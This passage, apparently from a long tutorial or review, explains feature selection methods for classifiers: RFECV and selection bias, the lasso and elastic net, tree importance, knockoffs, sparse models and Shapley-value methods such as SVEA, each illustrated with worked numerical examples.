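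A rule that breaks exact ties in favour of fewer features, like one used in *Gene selection and classification of microarray data using random forest*, doesn't help when scores differ slightly. The usual remedy is the one-standard-error rule, which keeps the smallest number of features whose average score is within one standard error of the best. The standard error is the standard deviation of the fold scores divided by the square root of the number of folds. Suppose the best average is 93.0%, with 55 features, and the five fold scores have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The standard error is 1/√5, or about 0.45 points, so any average of at least 92.55% qualifies. If 20 features reach 92.6%, the rule can keep 20 instead of 55.

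Scikit-learn's output includes the fold scores and their standard deviation for each feature subset size, so users can apply the rule themselves. The standard error is only approximate, because the folds share most of their training data. The rule may also drop features that make a small but real contribution, so it suits someone who wants a short checklist better than someone who wants every relevant feature.

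### How correlated features distort the ranking

When k copies of a feature share its weight equally, each has 1/k of the weight and 1/k² of the squared weight. A copy of a strong feature can therefore score below a weaker feature that has no copies. This does little harm if RFE removes one feature at a time, because retraining redistributes the removed copy's weight among the remaining copies.

Removing many features at once is riskier than removing one at a time. Suppose that a strong feature with a total weight of 2 appears in four copies, each with a weight of 0.5, alongside four unrelated features with weights of 0.6. Removing half of the eight features would remove all four copies and lose the strongest predictor. If RFE removed only one copy, the other three would have weights of about 0.67, and RFE would remove one of the weaker features next. Guyon and colleagues found that removing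 genes in chunks gave worse results only for sets of fewer than about 100 genes. They suggest removing chunks at first and single genes once a few hundred remain.

Even when features are removed one at a time, the ranking can be misleading. In their example with copies of x₁ and x₂, three identical copies of x₂ can rank second, fourth and fifth. A feature may therefore rank low only because it had a substitute. They also observed that a slight change in the set of features often produced a completely different order.

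Mori, Ikeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-validated feature selection using least-squares support vector machines for binary classification*, measured how correlation affects the final selection, but not the order of removal. They simulated 100 datasets at each of two correlations between neighbouring features, 0.35 and 0.70. Each dataset had 100 training cases and ten features, five of which determined the label apart from noise. They judged each selection by its F1 score, which combines the share of selected features that are among the true five with the share of the true five that are selected. For example, selecting six features, four of them among the true five, gives an F1 score of 2 × 4/(6 + 5), or 0.73.

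At the higher correlation, F1 scores fell for all seven methods compared, including scikit-learn's RFECV, but the classifiers' ability to rank positive cases above negative ones hardly changed. Mori and colleagues suggest that correlated features can substitute for each other in prediction, which makes the true ones harder to identify. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that RFECV has found the right features.

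### Selection bias

Cross-validation overestimates a classifier's accuracy if the features were chosen beforehand using all the data. Suppose there are 20 patients and 10,000 features, each a coin flip unrelated to the diagnosis. About 13 of the features will match the diagnosis in at least 17 of the 20 patients by chance. Someone who picks one of these and then cross-validates a classifier that uses it will measure an accuracy of at least 85%, because the feature was picked partly for matching the held-out patients. The classifier's accuracy on new patients will be 50%.

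Guyon and colleagues reported that two genes were enough to classify all 72 leukaemia patients correctly in leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one patient at a time. However, they had chosen the genes using all 72 patients, including those later held out. On the colon data, the same approach gave 98% accuracy with four genes.

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured the size of this selection bias. They split the 62 colon samples randomly in half, ran RFE on one half and tested the result on the other, and repeated this 50 times. The average test error never fell below 17.5%, whatever the number of genes. When they used all 62 samples for training, they estimated the bias at 10 to 15 percentage points for the colon data and 2 to 3 points for the leukaemia data, where the classes are easier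 to separate. The bias almost disappeared when they removed six colon samples with doubtful labels. They found this unsurprising, since a dataset without hard cases is easy to classify with any genes.

The bias also occurs with other selection methods. Ambroise and McLachlan also used forward selection with another linear classifier, and three genes gave an error of zero on the leukaemia data. When they repeated the selection inside cross-validation, the error was about 5%.

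*A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* notes that many publications still contained this error after it was well known. It also describes a milder form, in which researchers select candidate sets on training data alone but use the validation data to pick the best one. The chosen set's validation score is then too high, which is why Kohavi and John used a separate test set. The highest score on an RFECV curve has this problem, even though RFECV repeats the elimination in every fold.

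An unbiased estimate needs a second, outer layer of cross-validation:

1. Divide the data into parts and set one aside.
2. Run the whole of RFECV on the rest, including its own inner cross-validation and the final round of elimination.
3. Test the resulting classifier on the part set aside.
4. Repeat for each part and average the results.
5. Run RFECV once on all the data to get the features and classifier for actual use.

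The average from step 4 estimates how well the procedure works, and each round may select different features. *Enhancing Interpretability of Gene Signatures with Prior Biological Knowledge* uses this kind of nested design and builds its final list from features selected in at least a set number of outer rounds. Nesting requires a lot of computation. With 57 features and five parts at each level, steps 1 to 4 can take 1,710 rounds of training.

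### Searching all subsets instead of one path

RFE tries only one subset of each size, so with 20 features it tries 20 of more than a million possible subsets. It never reconsiders a feature it has removed. Mori and colleagues avoid this by treating selection as a single optimisation problem. A variable zⱼ is 1 if feature j is in the set and 0 if it isn't, and a solver looks for the values of z that give the smallest total error on the validation parts.

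The difficulty is that each choice of z requires training a new classifier for every fold. Mori and colleagues use a least-squares SVM, which penalises squared errors, so that the best weights satisfy a set of linear equations. For each selected feature,

wⱼ = γ Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b) xᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over the training cases of the fold, yᵢ is the label coded as −1 or +1, and γ sets the penalty for errors. The other weights are zero. With these equations as constraints, the solver can choose the features and the weights together.

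This made the direct approach much faster than an earlier version by Purcaru and colleagues that used ordinary SVMs. With 20 features, the two new versions took about 4 to 21 seconds on average, compared with 61 to 169 seconds for the earlier one. RFECV usually took less than half a second.

The new versions were not consistently better at finding the right features. With 20 features and the lower correlation, one of them had the best F1 scores when noise was high or moderate, but RFECV tied for best when noise was low. These results come from only five datasets per setting. With ten features, a method based on logistic regression often did best. A complete search finds the subset with the lowest validation error, but that subset may not be the true one, because some of a million subsets will fit 100 cases well by luck.

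A better search also doesn't help if the classifier is unsuitable. In the five-feature example, a least-squares SVM gives A and B zero weight, as an ordinary linear SVM does, so its accuracy would still be 80% even if all 32 subsets were searched.

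## Selection inside the classifier: the lasso, trees and small exact models

RFECV trains a classifier repeatedly to decide which features to drop, whereas an embedded method selects features while fitting the classifier. The best-known example is the lasso, which Tibshirani proposed in 1996 for predicting numbers. For classification, people usually combine it with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into the probability of a label.

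### Why an absolute-value penalty produces zeros

With labels coded as −1 and +1, the lasso classifier has the weights w and constant b that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

The first part, the logistic loss, is low when the weighted sum has the right sign for most cases. The second part penalises large weights, and a larger λ generally leaves fewer features. As with RFE, the features need a common scale first. Users generally choose λ by cross-validation.

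Moving one weight from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.01λ to the lasso's penalty, so the lasso makes this change only if it lowers the loss by more than that. Otherwise the weight stays at exactly zero. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights, so the same change adds only 0.0001λ, and almost every feature keeps at least a small weight.

Take the five-feature example, with every feature recoded as −1 or +1. If the lab test C is the only feature, the loss initially falls by 0.3 per unit of weight, so C gets no weight at all when λ is 0.3 or more. Below that, its weight is

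w = log[(0.8 − λ)/(0.2 + λ)],

which is 1.39 without a penalty, 0.85 at λ = 0.1 and 0.41 at λ = 0.2.

A, B and E get zero weight for the same reason as in a linear SVM. In a small sample, chance correlations move these weights slightly away from zero unless λ is large enough to prevent it.

Only the total weight of C and its copy D affects the predictions. At λ = 0.1, giving 0.85 to C and nothing to D results in the same loss, penalty and accuracy (80%) as the reverse, or as any split in between. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove that the lasso has no unique solution when features are identical. The software therefore determines which solution the user sees. An algorithm that starts from zero and adjusts one weight at a time gives the full 0.85 to whichever column comes first.

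The lasso could find the true rule if someone added a sixth feature recording whether A and B differ. That feature would get all the weight and C none. But with 1,000 original features, covering every pair would mean adding 499,500 such features.

### When the lasso finds the true features

Ordinary correlations can also mislead the lasso. In *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, Zhao and Yu (2006) work out when this happens. They assume the outcome is a weighted sum of some relevant features plus noise, and ask whether the lasso selects exactly those features as the sample grows.

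The answer depends on what they call the irrepresentable condition. Take an irrelevant feature and find the weights that best predict it from the relevant ones. Add up these weights, reversing the sign of any that belongs to a feature with a negative effect on the outcome. The total must lie strictly between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant feature. In matrix form,

|Σ₂₁ Σ₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| < 1,

where Σ₁₁ contains the covariances among the relevant features, Σ₂₁ contains those between irrelevant and relevant features, and β₁ contains the true weights. If the condition holds with some margin, the probability of a correct selection approaches 1. If it fails, no amount of data guarantees a correct selection, even for someone who could pick the best λ for each sample with hindsight.

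Zhao and Yu's smallest example has two independent relevant features and an irrelevant one, x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e, where e is noise. When the true weights are 2 and 3, the total is 4/3 and the condition fails. With 1,000 cases, x₃ entered the model first and stayed in as the penalty shrank. A weight of 1.5 on x₃ contributes almost the same to the prediction as weights of 1 on both x₁ and x₂, but its penalty is smaller (1.5 rather than 2). When the true weights are −2 and 3, the total is 0, and the lasso finds the right features at a suitable λ.

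Zhao and Yu tested how strict the condition is by drawing 1,000 random correlation matrices for each of many settings and counting how many met it.

| Number of features | One eighth relevant | One quarter relevant | Half relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 73% | 34% |
| 32 | 83% | 22% | 1% |
| 128 | 43% | under 1% | 0% |
| 256 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Correlations in real data are not random draws, so these percentages are only a rough guide. Zhao and Yu also show that the condition always holds when the features form a sequence and the correlation between two features shrinks by a constant factor with each step between them. Simulations of the lasso often use this design, which can make the method look more reliable than it is on other data.

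When the condition fails, the lasso often selects too many features. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) shows that the estimated weights can still approach the true ones, so the false features may end up with only small weights. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008), a review, suggests using the lasso to make a shortlist and then selecting again from that list. It also notes that the best penalty for prediction is smaller than the best one for selection, so anyone who chooses λ by cross-validated accuracy should expect to select some noise features.

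### Keeping correlated features together

Zou and Hastie's elastic net adds a squared penalty to the lasso's. For numerical outcomes, it minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ₁ Σⱼ |wⱼ| + λ₂ Σⱼ wⱼ²,

followed by a rescaling that undoes some of the shrinkage. For classification, a loss such as the logistic one replaces the squared error. The squared penalty settles the tie between C and D. A weight of 0.85 on C alone costs 0.72λ₂, while half of that on each costs 0.36λ₂, so the two features share the weight equally.

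Similar features get similar weights. If two standardised features have correlation ρ and weights of the same sign, their weights differ by at most √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂ times the sum of the absolute values of the outcomes. *Sparse Learning and Class Probability Estimation with Weighted Support Vector Machines* (2023) proves a similar bound for a broad class of classifiers.

Zou and Hastie proposed the elastic net with gene data in mind, where genes in the same biological pathway are often highly correlated. The lasso tends to keep one gene from such a group, and may keep a different one if the sample changes slightly. The lasso also cannot keep more features than there are cases, so it could select at most 72 of the 7,129 genes in the leukaemia data. The elastic net has neither limitation, so it is better suited to finding all the relevant genes. But it is still a linear method, so it gives A and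 B no weight.

### Importance scores from trees and forests

Together, the hundreds of trees in a random forest may use nearly every feature, so users rank features by importance and keep the top ones. The usual impurity-based score, Gini importance, is quick to compute but favours features with many possible split points.

A tree-growing algorithm tries every split of every feature and keeps the best. A feature with two categories offers one split, while a feature with k unordered categories offers 2^(k−1) − 1, which is 7 for four categories and 524,287 for twenty. The more splits a feature offers, the more likely it is that one will look good by chance. Suppose a useless feature has 20 categories with six cases in each, and half of all cases are positive. Predicting the majority class in each category classifies about 66% of the training cases correctly. An informative two-category feature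 that classifies 60% correctly would usually lose to it.

In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) simulated 120 cases with one continuous feature and four categorical ones with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. When none of the features was informative, Gini importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories. When the two-category feature matched the class 70% of the time, Gini importance still failed to single it out.

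Strobl and colleagues also tested permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much accuracy falls. It correctly averaged about zero for useless features, but varied more for those with many categories. The informative feature ranked first in 93% of simulations when it was right 70% of the time, but in only 41% when it was right 60% of the time. They raised these figures to 99% and 73% with a forest that samples cases without replacement and chooses features by a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories. In *The revival of the Gini importance?*, Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) propose a correction to Gini importance that adds little computing time.

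Even an unbiased score has no natural cut-off. Müller, Hornung and colleagues (2026), in *ShadowVIMP*, cite an Alzheimer's study that kept the 15 highest-ranked biomarkers, and note that such a rule selects features even if all of them are useless. Boruta, an earlier method, adds a shuffled "shadow" copy of every feature and compares each real feature with the highest-scoring shadow. ShadowVIMP shuffles whole rows instead of single columns, so the shadows keep the correlations among the real features. It also produces p-values.

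### Knockoffs

A shuffled copy loses its connection with the other real features as well as with the label. An irrelevant feature may therefore score higher than its copy just because it is correlated with a relevant one. Barber and Candès (2015) introduced knockoffs in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*. Each knockoff is an artificial feature, built without using the label, that has the same correlations with the other features as its original does.

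The method then fits a lasso to the originals and knockoffs together, starting with a penalty so high that every weight is zero and gradually lowering it. For each pair, W is the penalty at which the first of the two enters the model. It is positive if the original enters first and negative if the knockoff does. For an irrelevant feature, the sign is a coin flip, so the number of large negative scores indicates how many of the large positive ones are false. To keep the expected share of false selections at or below q, a version called knockoff+ uses the smallest threshold t for which

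(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

Suppose ten features score 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, −3, 2, 1.5 and −1, and q is 20%. At t = 4, the ratio is 1/6, or 17%, which is below q. At t = 3, it rises to 2/6, and it stays above 20% at all lower thresholds. Knockoff+ therefore selects the six features that score 4 or more.

The original guarantee covers linear models with normally distributed noise and more cases than features. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) extended it to classification and to any relationship between features and label, if the joint distribution of the features is known. A selected feature counts as correct only if it is strongly relevant.

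Candès and colleagues use two coins like A and B to show why this definition is better than testing features one at a time. To find A and B, W has to come from a model that can represent interactions, such as a random forest, because a lasso would give both features zero weight. With such a model, A and B would score clearly higher than their knockoffs. C and D would score no higher than theirs, because a knockoff that preserves the exact match between them has to be identical to both. But knockoff+ would select nothing at q = 20%, because the ratio cannot fall to 1/5 with fewer than five selections. Selecting just A and B requires q to be at least 50%.

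Using knockoffs on genetic data from a study of Crohn's disease, Candès and colleagues made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis. *Model Selection for SLOPE Models* (2026) notes that the method doubles the number of features, which can require a lot of computation. It also describes versions that combine several runs, since each run generates its knockoffs at random.

### Models built to be small

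The lasso keeps a model small by penalising the size of its weights. Other methods penalise the size of the model directly and search for the best one. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, look for the tree of limited depth that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves,

where a leaf is an end point of the tree. At λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct more than 1% of the cases to be worth adding.

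In the five-feature example, a tree that splits on A and then on B has four leaves and makes no errors, so its penalized error is 4λ. A single split on C has a penalized error of 0.2 + 2λ. For any λ below 0.1, the best tree uses exactly A and B. A greedy algorithm, which takes the best split at each step, would start with C or D and stop at 80% accuracy, as in the RFE example.

Exact search keeps track of the best tree found so far and discards any partial tree that cannot beat it. This can still be slow, so Babbar and colleagues propose SPLIT, an algorithm that considers all combinations of splits only near the top of the tree. It first assumes greedy splits below that level, then replaces them with optimal subtrees. In the five-feature example, looking one split ahead is enough because once A is at the top, B is the obvious next choice. On a bicycle rental dataset, SPLIT took about 10 seconds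 and an exact method took about 1,000, with similar results.

Exact search usually improves accuracy only modestly. Babbar and colleagues cite earlier work that found an average gap of 1 to 2 percentage points between greedy and optimal trees, although the gap reached 10 points on some datasets. They also prove that on some datasets SPLIT is almost perfect while a greedy tree is close to chance.

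Scoring systems, another kind of small model, assign each feature a whole number of points and compare the total with a threshold, so a doctor can apply them by hand. The SLIM algorithm finds them by minimising the share of errors plus a penalty for each feature used. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes later versions that use the logistic loss and so produce probabilities. In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) instead maximise net benefit, which credits true positives and subtracts false positives according to how harmful they are.

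*Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) gives an example of a classifier that predicts whether credit-card clients will default. It was 84.2% accurate on the training data and 80% accurate on the test data. About 78% of the clients in the full dataset did not default, so always predicting "no default" would be almost as accurate.

### Is the whole model an explanation?

The case for embedded selection is strongest with these small models. In a short scoring system, the selected features and their points are the whole model, so anyone can recalculate a prediction. A filter or wrapper may instead pass its features to a classifier that nobody can read, and a separate method then has to approximate what that classifier does.

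This advantage, however, comes from the model's size and form, not from selecting features during training. A random forest also selects features as it trains, but its hundreds of trees are too many to read. A filter followed by a four-leaf tree is as readable as any embedded method. Even short scoring systems take some effort to use. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) warns that adding terms such as +5 and −3 under time pressure may lead to mistakes.

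A readable model can also give a wrong picture of the data. The best scoring system for the five-feature example, with the features again coded 0 and 1, gives 1 point each for A and B and 2 points for C, and predicts disease at 3 points or more. It is 85% accurate, better than C alone, because it rules out disease when the test is positive but the patient carries neither variant. Variant A causes disease in patients without B and prevents it in patients with B, but a reader of this system would conclude that A raises the risk. Another system, equally accurate, would lead the reader to conclude that A is protective. It subtracts 1 point each for A and B, still gives 2 points for C, and predicts disease at 1 point or more.

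Real datasets can have many such alternatives. With λ = 0.02 and a maximum depth of five, Babbar and colleagues found 27 trees within 0.01 of the best cost on a dataset about reoffending, 528 on one about home loans and 850 on one about spam. A feature missing from one of these trees may appear in another that is practically as good.

### What a zero weight shows

A zero weight means that changing the feature alone will not change this classifier's predictions. Drawing conclusions about the data from it requires further assumptions. Candès and colleagues prove that if the logistic regression model is correct and no feature is perfectly predictable from the others, a true weight of zero means that the feature adds nothing once the others are known. The lasso's zero is also only an estimate, and it depends on λ. In the five-feature example, a zero weight from the lasso can have four different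 explanations.

| Feature with zero weight | Reason | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | its effect reverses with the value of the other | strong |
| C, if λ is 0.3 or more | the penalty outweighs the gain | weak |
| D, if C has all the weight | C provides the same information | weak |
| E | it has no information about the label | none |

A non-zero weight also doesn't prove that a feature adds information. Candès and colleagues give the example of a feature that records only whether another feature is positive. This feature can have a true weight of 1 in a logistic model, even though it adds no information once the other feature's value is known.

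Refitting the model can rule out some of the explanations. Lowering λ brings C back into the model, and removing C shifts its weight to D, while E stays at zero in a large sample. But A and B also stay at zero, so refitting the lasso on these five features can't distinguish the two that determine the label from noise.

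## Dividing a classifier's training error among features by Shapley value

A feature's lasso weight depends on which other features are in the model, so if one feature is a copy of another, the copy can get all the weight and the original none. A filter that scores each feature separately avoids this problem but misses interactions. Shapley values are a compromise between the two, averaging what a feature adds to every possible subset of the others.

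### Sharing a payoff among players

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group might divide what its members earn together. A cooperative game has a set N of n players and a function v that gives the worth of every subset, or coalition, of players. The empty coalition is worth zero.

*Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) illustrates the Shapley value with a taxi ride. Players 1 and 2 live on the way to player 3's home. The ride is worth 3 to the driver if it ends at player 1's home, 7 at player 2's and 10 at player 3's, so a coalition of players is worth as much as the ride to its farthest member's home. The players join one at a time, and each is credited with the value they add to the ride. This credit depends on the order in which they join, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders.

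| Order of joining | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 1 | 3 | 6 |

With many players, it is easier to sum over coalitions than over orders. The Shapley value of player j is

φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

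where S runs over all coalitions without j and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the players in S come before j.

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties, usually called axioms:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to v(N), the worth of the whole group.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
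- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every coalition get the same credit.
- Additivity: if the payoffs of two games are added together, so are the credits.

In feature selection, the players are the features, and v(S) is the performance of a model trained on the features in S. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) explains what the axioms mean in this setting. Efficiency, for example, means that the features' scores add up to the performance of the full model.

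The axioms describe how to divide credit fairly, which is different from selecting features well. In the taxi example, player 3 alone brings in the full value of the ride, yet players 1 and 2 still receive credit. Symmetry gives two copies of a feature equal scores, although a short list needs only one. *Feature Importance* (2023) also questions why importance should be additive when features interact, and asks what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean, which depends entirely on the choice of v.

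### The first selection algorithm

*Feature Selection Based on the Shapley Value* (Cohen, Dror and Ruppin, 2005) introduced the Contribution-Selection Algorithm. Its payoff v(S) is the validation accuracy of a classifier trained on the feature subset S. The algorithm estimates each feature's Shapley value from random orders of small groups of features, assuming that most important interactions involve only a few features. The forward version adds the highest-scoring features, the backward version removes the lowest-scoring ones, and both recalculate the scores after every round.

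Cohen and colleagues tested the algorithm on seven datasets with 278 to 20,000 features and report that the backward version was the most accurate on five. The clearest gain was on heart arrhythmia data, where 21 of 278 features gave 84.2% accuracy, compared with 80% for the best competing method and 76.4% without selection. Other gains were smaller. On colon cancer data, the algorithm tied with a mutual-information filter at 90.9%, or 20 of 22 test patients.

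Unlike methods that add or remove features in rounds, SVEA (Shapley value based error apportioning) doesn't require the user to choose a stopping threshold or how many features to add or remove in each round.

### How SVEA scores a feature

Tripathi and colleagues define the payoff by a linear classifier's error on its own training data. They measure this error by the hinge loss, the same loss that SVMs use. With labels coded as −1 and +1, a case whose weighted sum is f costs

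max(0, 1 − yf).

A positive case with f = 0.4 has a loss of 0.6, and a negative case with the same f has a loss of 1.4. The loss is zero only if f has the right sign and is at least 1 in size. For each subset S of the features, SVEA finds the weights that minimise the average loss using only those features. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

Call the resulting error err(S), and let c be the error with no features, when the classifier can only give every case the same score. The value of a subset is the error it removes:

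v(S) = c − err(S).

SVEA calculates each feature's Shapley value φⱼ in this game and turns it into a share of the error:

eⱼ = c/n − φⱼ.

Each feature's score is an equal share of the original error minus the error that the feature removes. The scores add up to err(N), the training error of the classifier with all the features.

Suppose a classifier has a training error of 0.3 with only the first of two features, 0.8 with only the second, and 0.25 with both. The first feature's score is (0.3 + 0.25 − 0.8)/2 = −0.125, and the second's is (0.8 + 0.25 − 0.3)/2 = 0.375. The two scores add up to 0.25, the error with both features.

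SVEA keeps the features with negative scores. Tripathi and colleagues compare such a feature to a player who could do the job alone and demands payment for joining the others. They prove that when there are only two features, a feature's score is zero or negative if the training error with it alone is less than half the error with the other alone. They present zero as a universal threshold that needs no tuning, and they argue that the scores are interpretable because each is a share of the training error.

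A technical advantage of using training error is that no feature has a negative Shapley value. Adding a feature can never increase the error, because the classifier can give it a weight of zero. But in a finite sample, even a noise feature usually reduces training error slightly by chance. Of the six feature-selection methods that Rozemberczki and colleagues list, SVEA is the only one whose payoff is training loss.

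### The five-feature example as two different games

The following scores come from applying Tripathi and colleagues' formula to the five-feature example, which their paper does not use, and assume a very large sample. As before, A and B together determine the label, and C and its copy D match it 80% of the time.

With no features, the hinge loss is 1. With C, the best classifier scores each case +1 or −1 according to the test. The loss is 0 for the 80% of cases that the test gets right and 2 for the other 20%, so the average error is 0.4. Adding A and B does not reduce it, for the same reason that a linear SVM gives them zero weight. Any subset with C or D therefore has a value of 0.6, and every other subset has a value of 0.

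C contributes the 0.6 when it comes before D, which happens in half of all orders, so its Shapley value is 0.3. D's value is also 0.3, and the values of A, B and E are zero. Since c/n is 1/5, C and D each score 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, while A, B and E each score 0.2. SVEA therefore keeps C and D, the two noisy copies, and rejects the pair that determines the label.

The result changes if the payoff is the accuracy of the best possible classifier of any kind, minus the 50% that guessing achieves. A subset then has a payoff of 0.5 if it contains both A and B, 0.3 if it contains C or D but not both A and B, and 0 otherwise. C adds 0.3 if it comes before D, unless A and B both come before C. This happens in 5 of 12 orders, so C's Shapley value is 0.3 × 5/12 = 0.125. A adds nothing unless B is already present. If B is present, A adds 0.5 when C and D are both absent (1 order in 12) and 0.2 otherwise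 (5 in 12). A's Shapley value is 0.5/12 + 0.2 × 5/12, which is also 0.125.

| Feature | Shapley value, linear hinge loss | SVEA score | Shapley value, best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.125 |
| D | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.125 |
| E | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

SVEA therefore fails to detect A and B because its classifier is linear, not because of the Shapley formula. Shapley values account for interactions among features, as Tripathi and colleagues say, but only for interactions that the underlying classifier can use.

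The second game separates all four relevant features from the noise, which helps someone who wants the full list but not someone who wants the smallest sufficient set. Picking two of the four tied features at random gives the perfect pair one time in six. The features also tie only because the test is right 80% of the time. If it were right 85% of the time, C and D would get 0.146 each and A and B only 0.104, so the copies would again rank highest.

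Fryer and colleagues show the same weakness with a numerical outcome. Their outcome is the sum of three independent features plus noise, and a fourth feature, Z, is the same sum with different noise. Z adds no information about the outcome once the other three are known. Yet if the payoff is the share of variation explained, Z gets a Shapley value of 0.26 and the others get 0.16 each. Selecting the three features with the highest values would therefore keep Z and drop one of the features in the sum.

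Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, attribute the problem to averaging over subsets. They take the minimum instead, so a feature has to be useful alongside every subset of the others. This removes redundant features such as C and D, each of which adds nothing when the other is present. But it also removes A and B, because neither adds anything without the other. Their proof that the minimum works assumes that a feature that adds nothing to one subset still adds nothing when more features are included. A and B violate this assumption, so in the five-feature example MinShap would select nothing.

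### What the zero threshold depends on

A score below zero means that φⱼ is greater than c/n, so the threshold depends on the number of features. In the five-feature example, SVEA keeps C and D because each has a φⱼ of 0.3, which is greater than 1/5. Deleting any two of the three features that score 0.2 raises the threshold to 1/3. C and D still remove as much error as before, but they now score 0.033 each, and SVEA keeps no features.

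More copies can have the same effect. If the dataset contained five copies of the test along with A, B and E, each copy would have a Shapley value of 0.12 and the threshold would be 0.125, so no feature would pass.

The average score is err(N)/n, which is never negative, so if all features share the credit equally, none can score below zero, however useful they are. If a linear classifier separates the classes perfectly, the scores add up to zero, so some must be negative unless all are zero. Tripathi and colleagues warn against reading the negative scores on one such dataset, Iris0, as a sign of importance. The same warning would apply to most gene data. With 2,000 genes and 62 samples, for example, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels perfectly, even randomly shuffled ones.

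### Sampling orders and samples

An exact calculation needs the error of every subset, which for 22 features means solving more than four million linear programs. For datasets with ten or more features, Tripathi and colleagues use an approximation by Castro and colleagues:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Add the features in that order and record how much each one reduces the error.
3. Repeat, and average each feature's reductions.

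The software solves the linear program for each subset of features only once, when the subset first comes up, and stores the result. With 22 features and 100 random orders, it solves about 2,000 linear programs. On datasets small enough to calculate the Shapley values exactly, estimates from 100 orders were off by 0.5% to 10%. With 1,000 orders, the largest error fell to 4%.

Tripathi and colleagues consider 100 orders sufficient because only the sign of the score matters, and they found that more orders did not change the signs. However, in five trials with different training data from a heart disease dataset with 13 features, SVEA selected four different sets of features. Features 12 and 13 appeared in all of them, while 3, 9 and 11 appeared in only some. Tripathi and colleagues suspect that the random orders caused this variation, but the changing training data could also be responsible.

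They deal with the second source of variation through confidence intervals. They split a large dataset into separate subsamples, each with six times as many cases as features, and calculate the scores in every one. They then average the scores over groups of 30 subsamples. If G is the number of groups, ēⱼ the mean of the group averages and sⱼ their standard deviation, the interval is

ēⱼ ± t × sⱼ/√G,

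where t comes from the t-distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. A feature counts as important if its whole interval lies below zero. On the three real datasets where they tried this, every feature's interval fell clearly on one side.

The method needs a lot of data. The Magic gamma-ray telescope dataset has ten features, so each subsample has 60 cases and each group uses 1,800. Its 19,020 cases are enough for ten groups. The intervals describe the average score in samples of 60 cases, where a linear classifier with ten features overfits more than it would on the whole dataset.

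A feature may get a high Shapley score because of noise, and testing it on the same data used to select it makes it look more significant than it is. In *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models*, Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026) derive p-values that correct for the selection. Their guarantee is exact but covers only numerical outcomes with normally distributed noise of known variance, so it does not apply directly to classifiers.

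### Accuracy with the selected features

SVEA works as intended on simulated data with main effects. Tripathi and colleagues generated 3,000 cases with five features, two of which had different averages in the two classes. Only those two scored below zero. A linear classifier was 71.5% accurate with the first, 69% with the second, 81.8% with both and 82% with all five. RFECV and ReliefF found the same two features.

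On real data, they trained several kinds of classifier on all the features, then on only those with negative scores. The table gives the average test accuracy of two of these classifiers, a linear SVM and a random forest of very shallow trees.

| Dataset | Features kept | SVM, all | SVM, selected | Forest, all | Forest, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima | 1 of 8 | 77% | 75% | 73% | 72% |
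| Heart | 3 of 13 | 84% | 81% | 82% | 84% |
| Thyroid | 1 of 5 | 89% | 83% | 93% | 76% |
| Magic | 1 of 10 | 79% | 74% | 75% | 73% |
| IJCNN | 5 of 22 | 91% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The heart result is the most convincing. None of the three selected features gave more than 77% on its own, so the combination did better than any of them. In the Pima diabetes data, the selected feature is blood glucose. That is a sensible choice, but doctors diagnose diabetes by measuring glucose, so almost any method should find it.

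Tripathi and colleagues summarise these results by dividing the accuracy with the selected features by the accuracy with all of them. The ratio is close to 1 in most cases, but it can make a selection look better than it is when one class is much larger than the other. About 90% of IJCNN's test cases belong to one class, so a classifier that ignored every feature would be about as accurate as the linear SVM. With a nonlinear SVM, using only the selected features lowered accuracy on IJCNN from 97.9% to 95.7%, which doubled the number of errors but still gives a ratio of 0.98.

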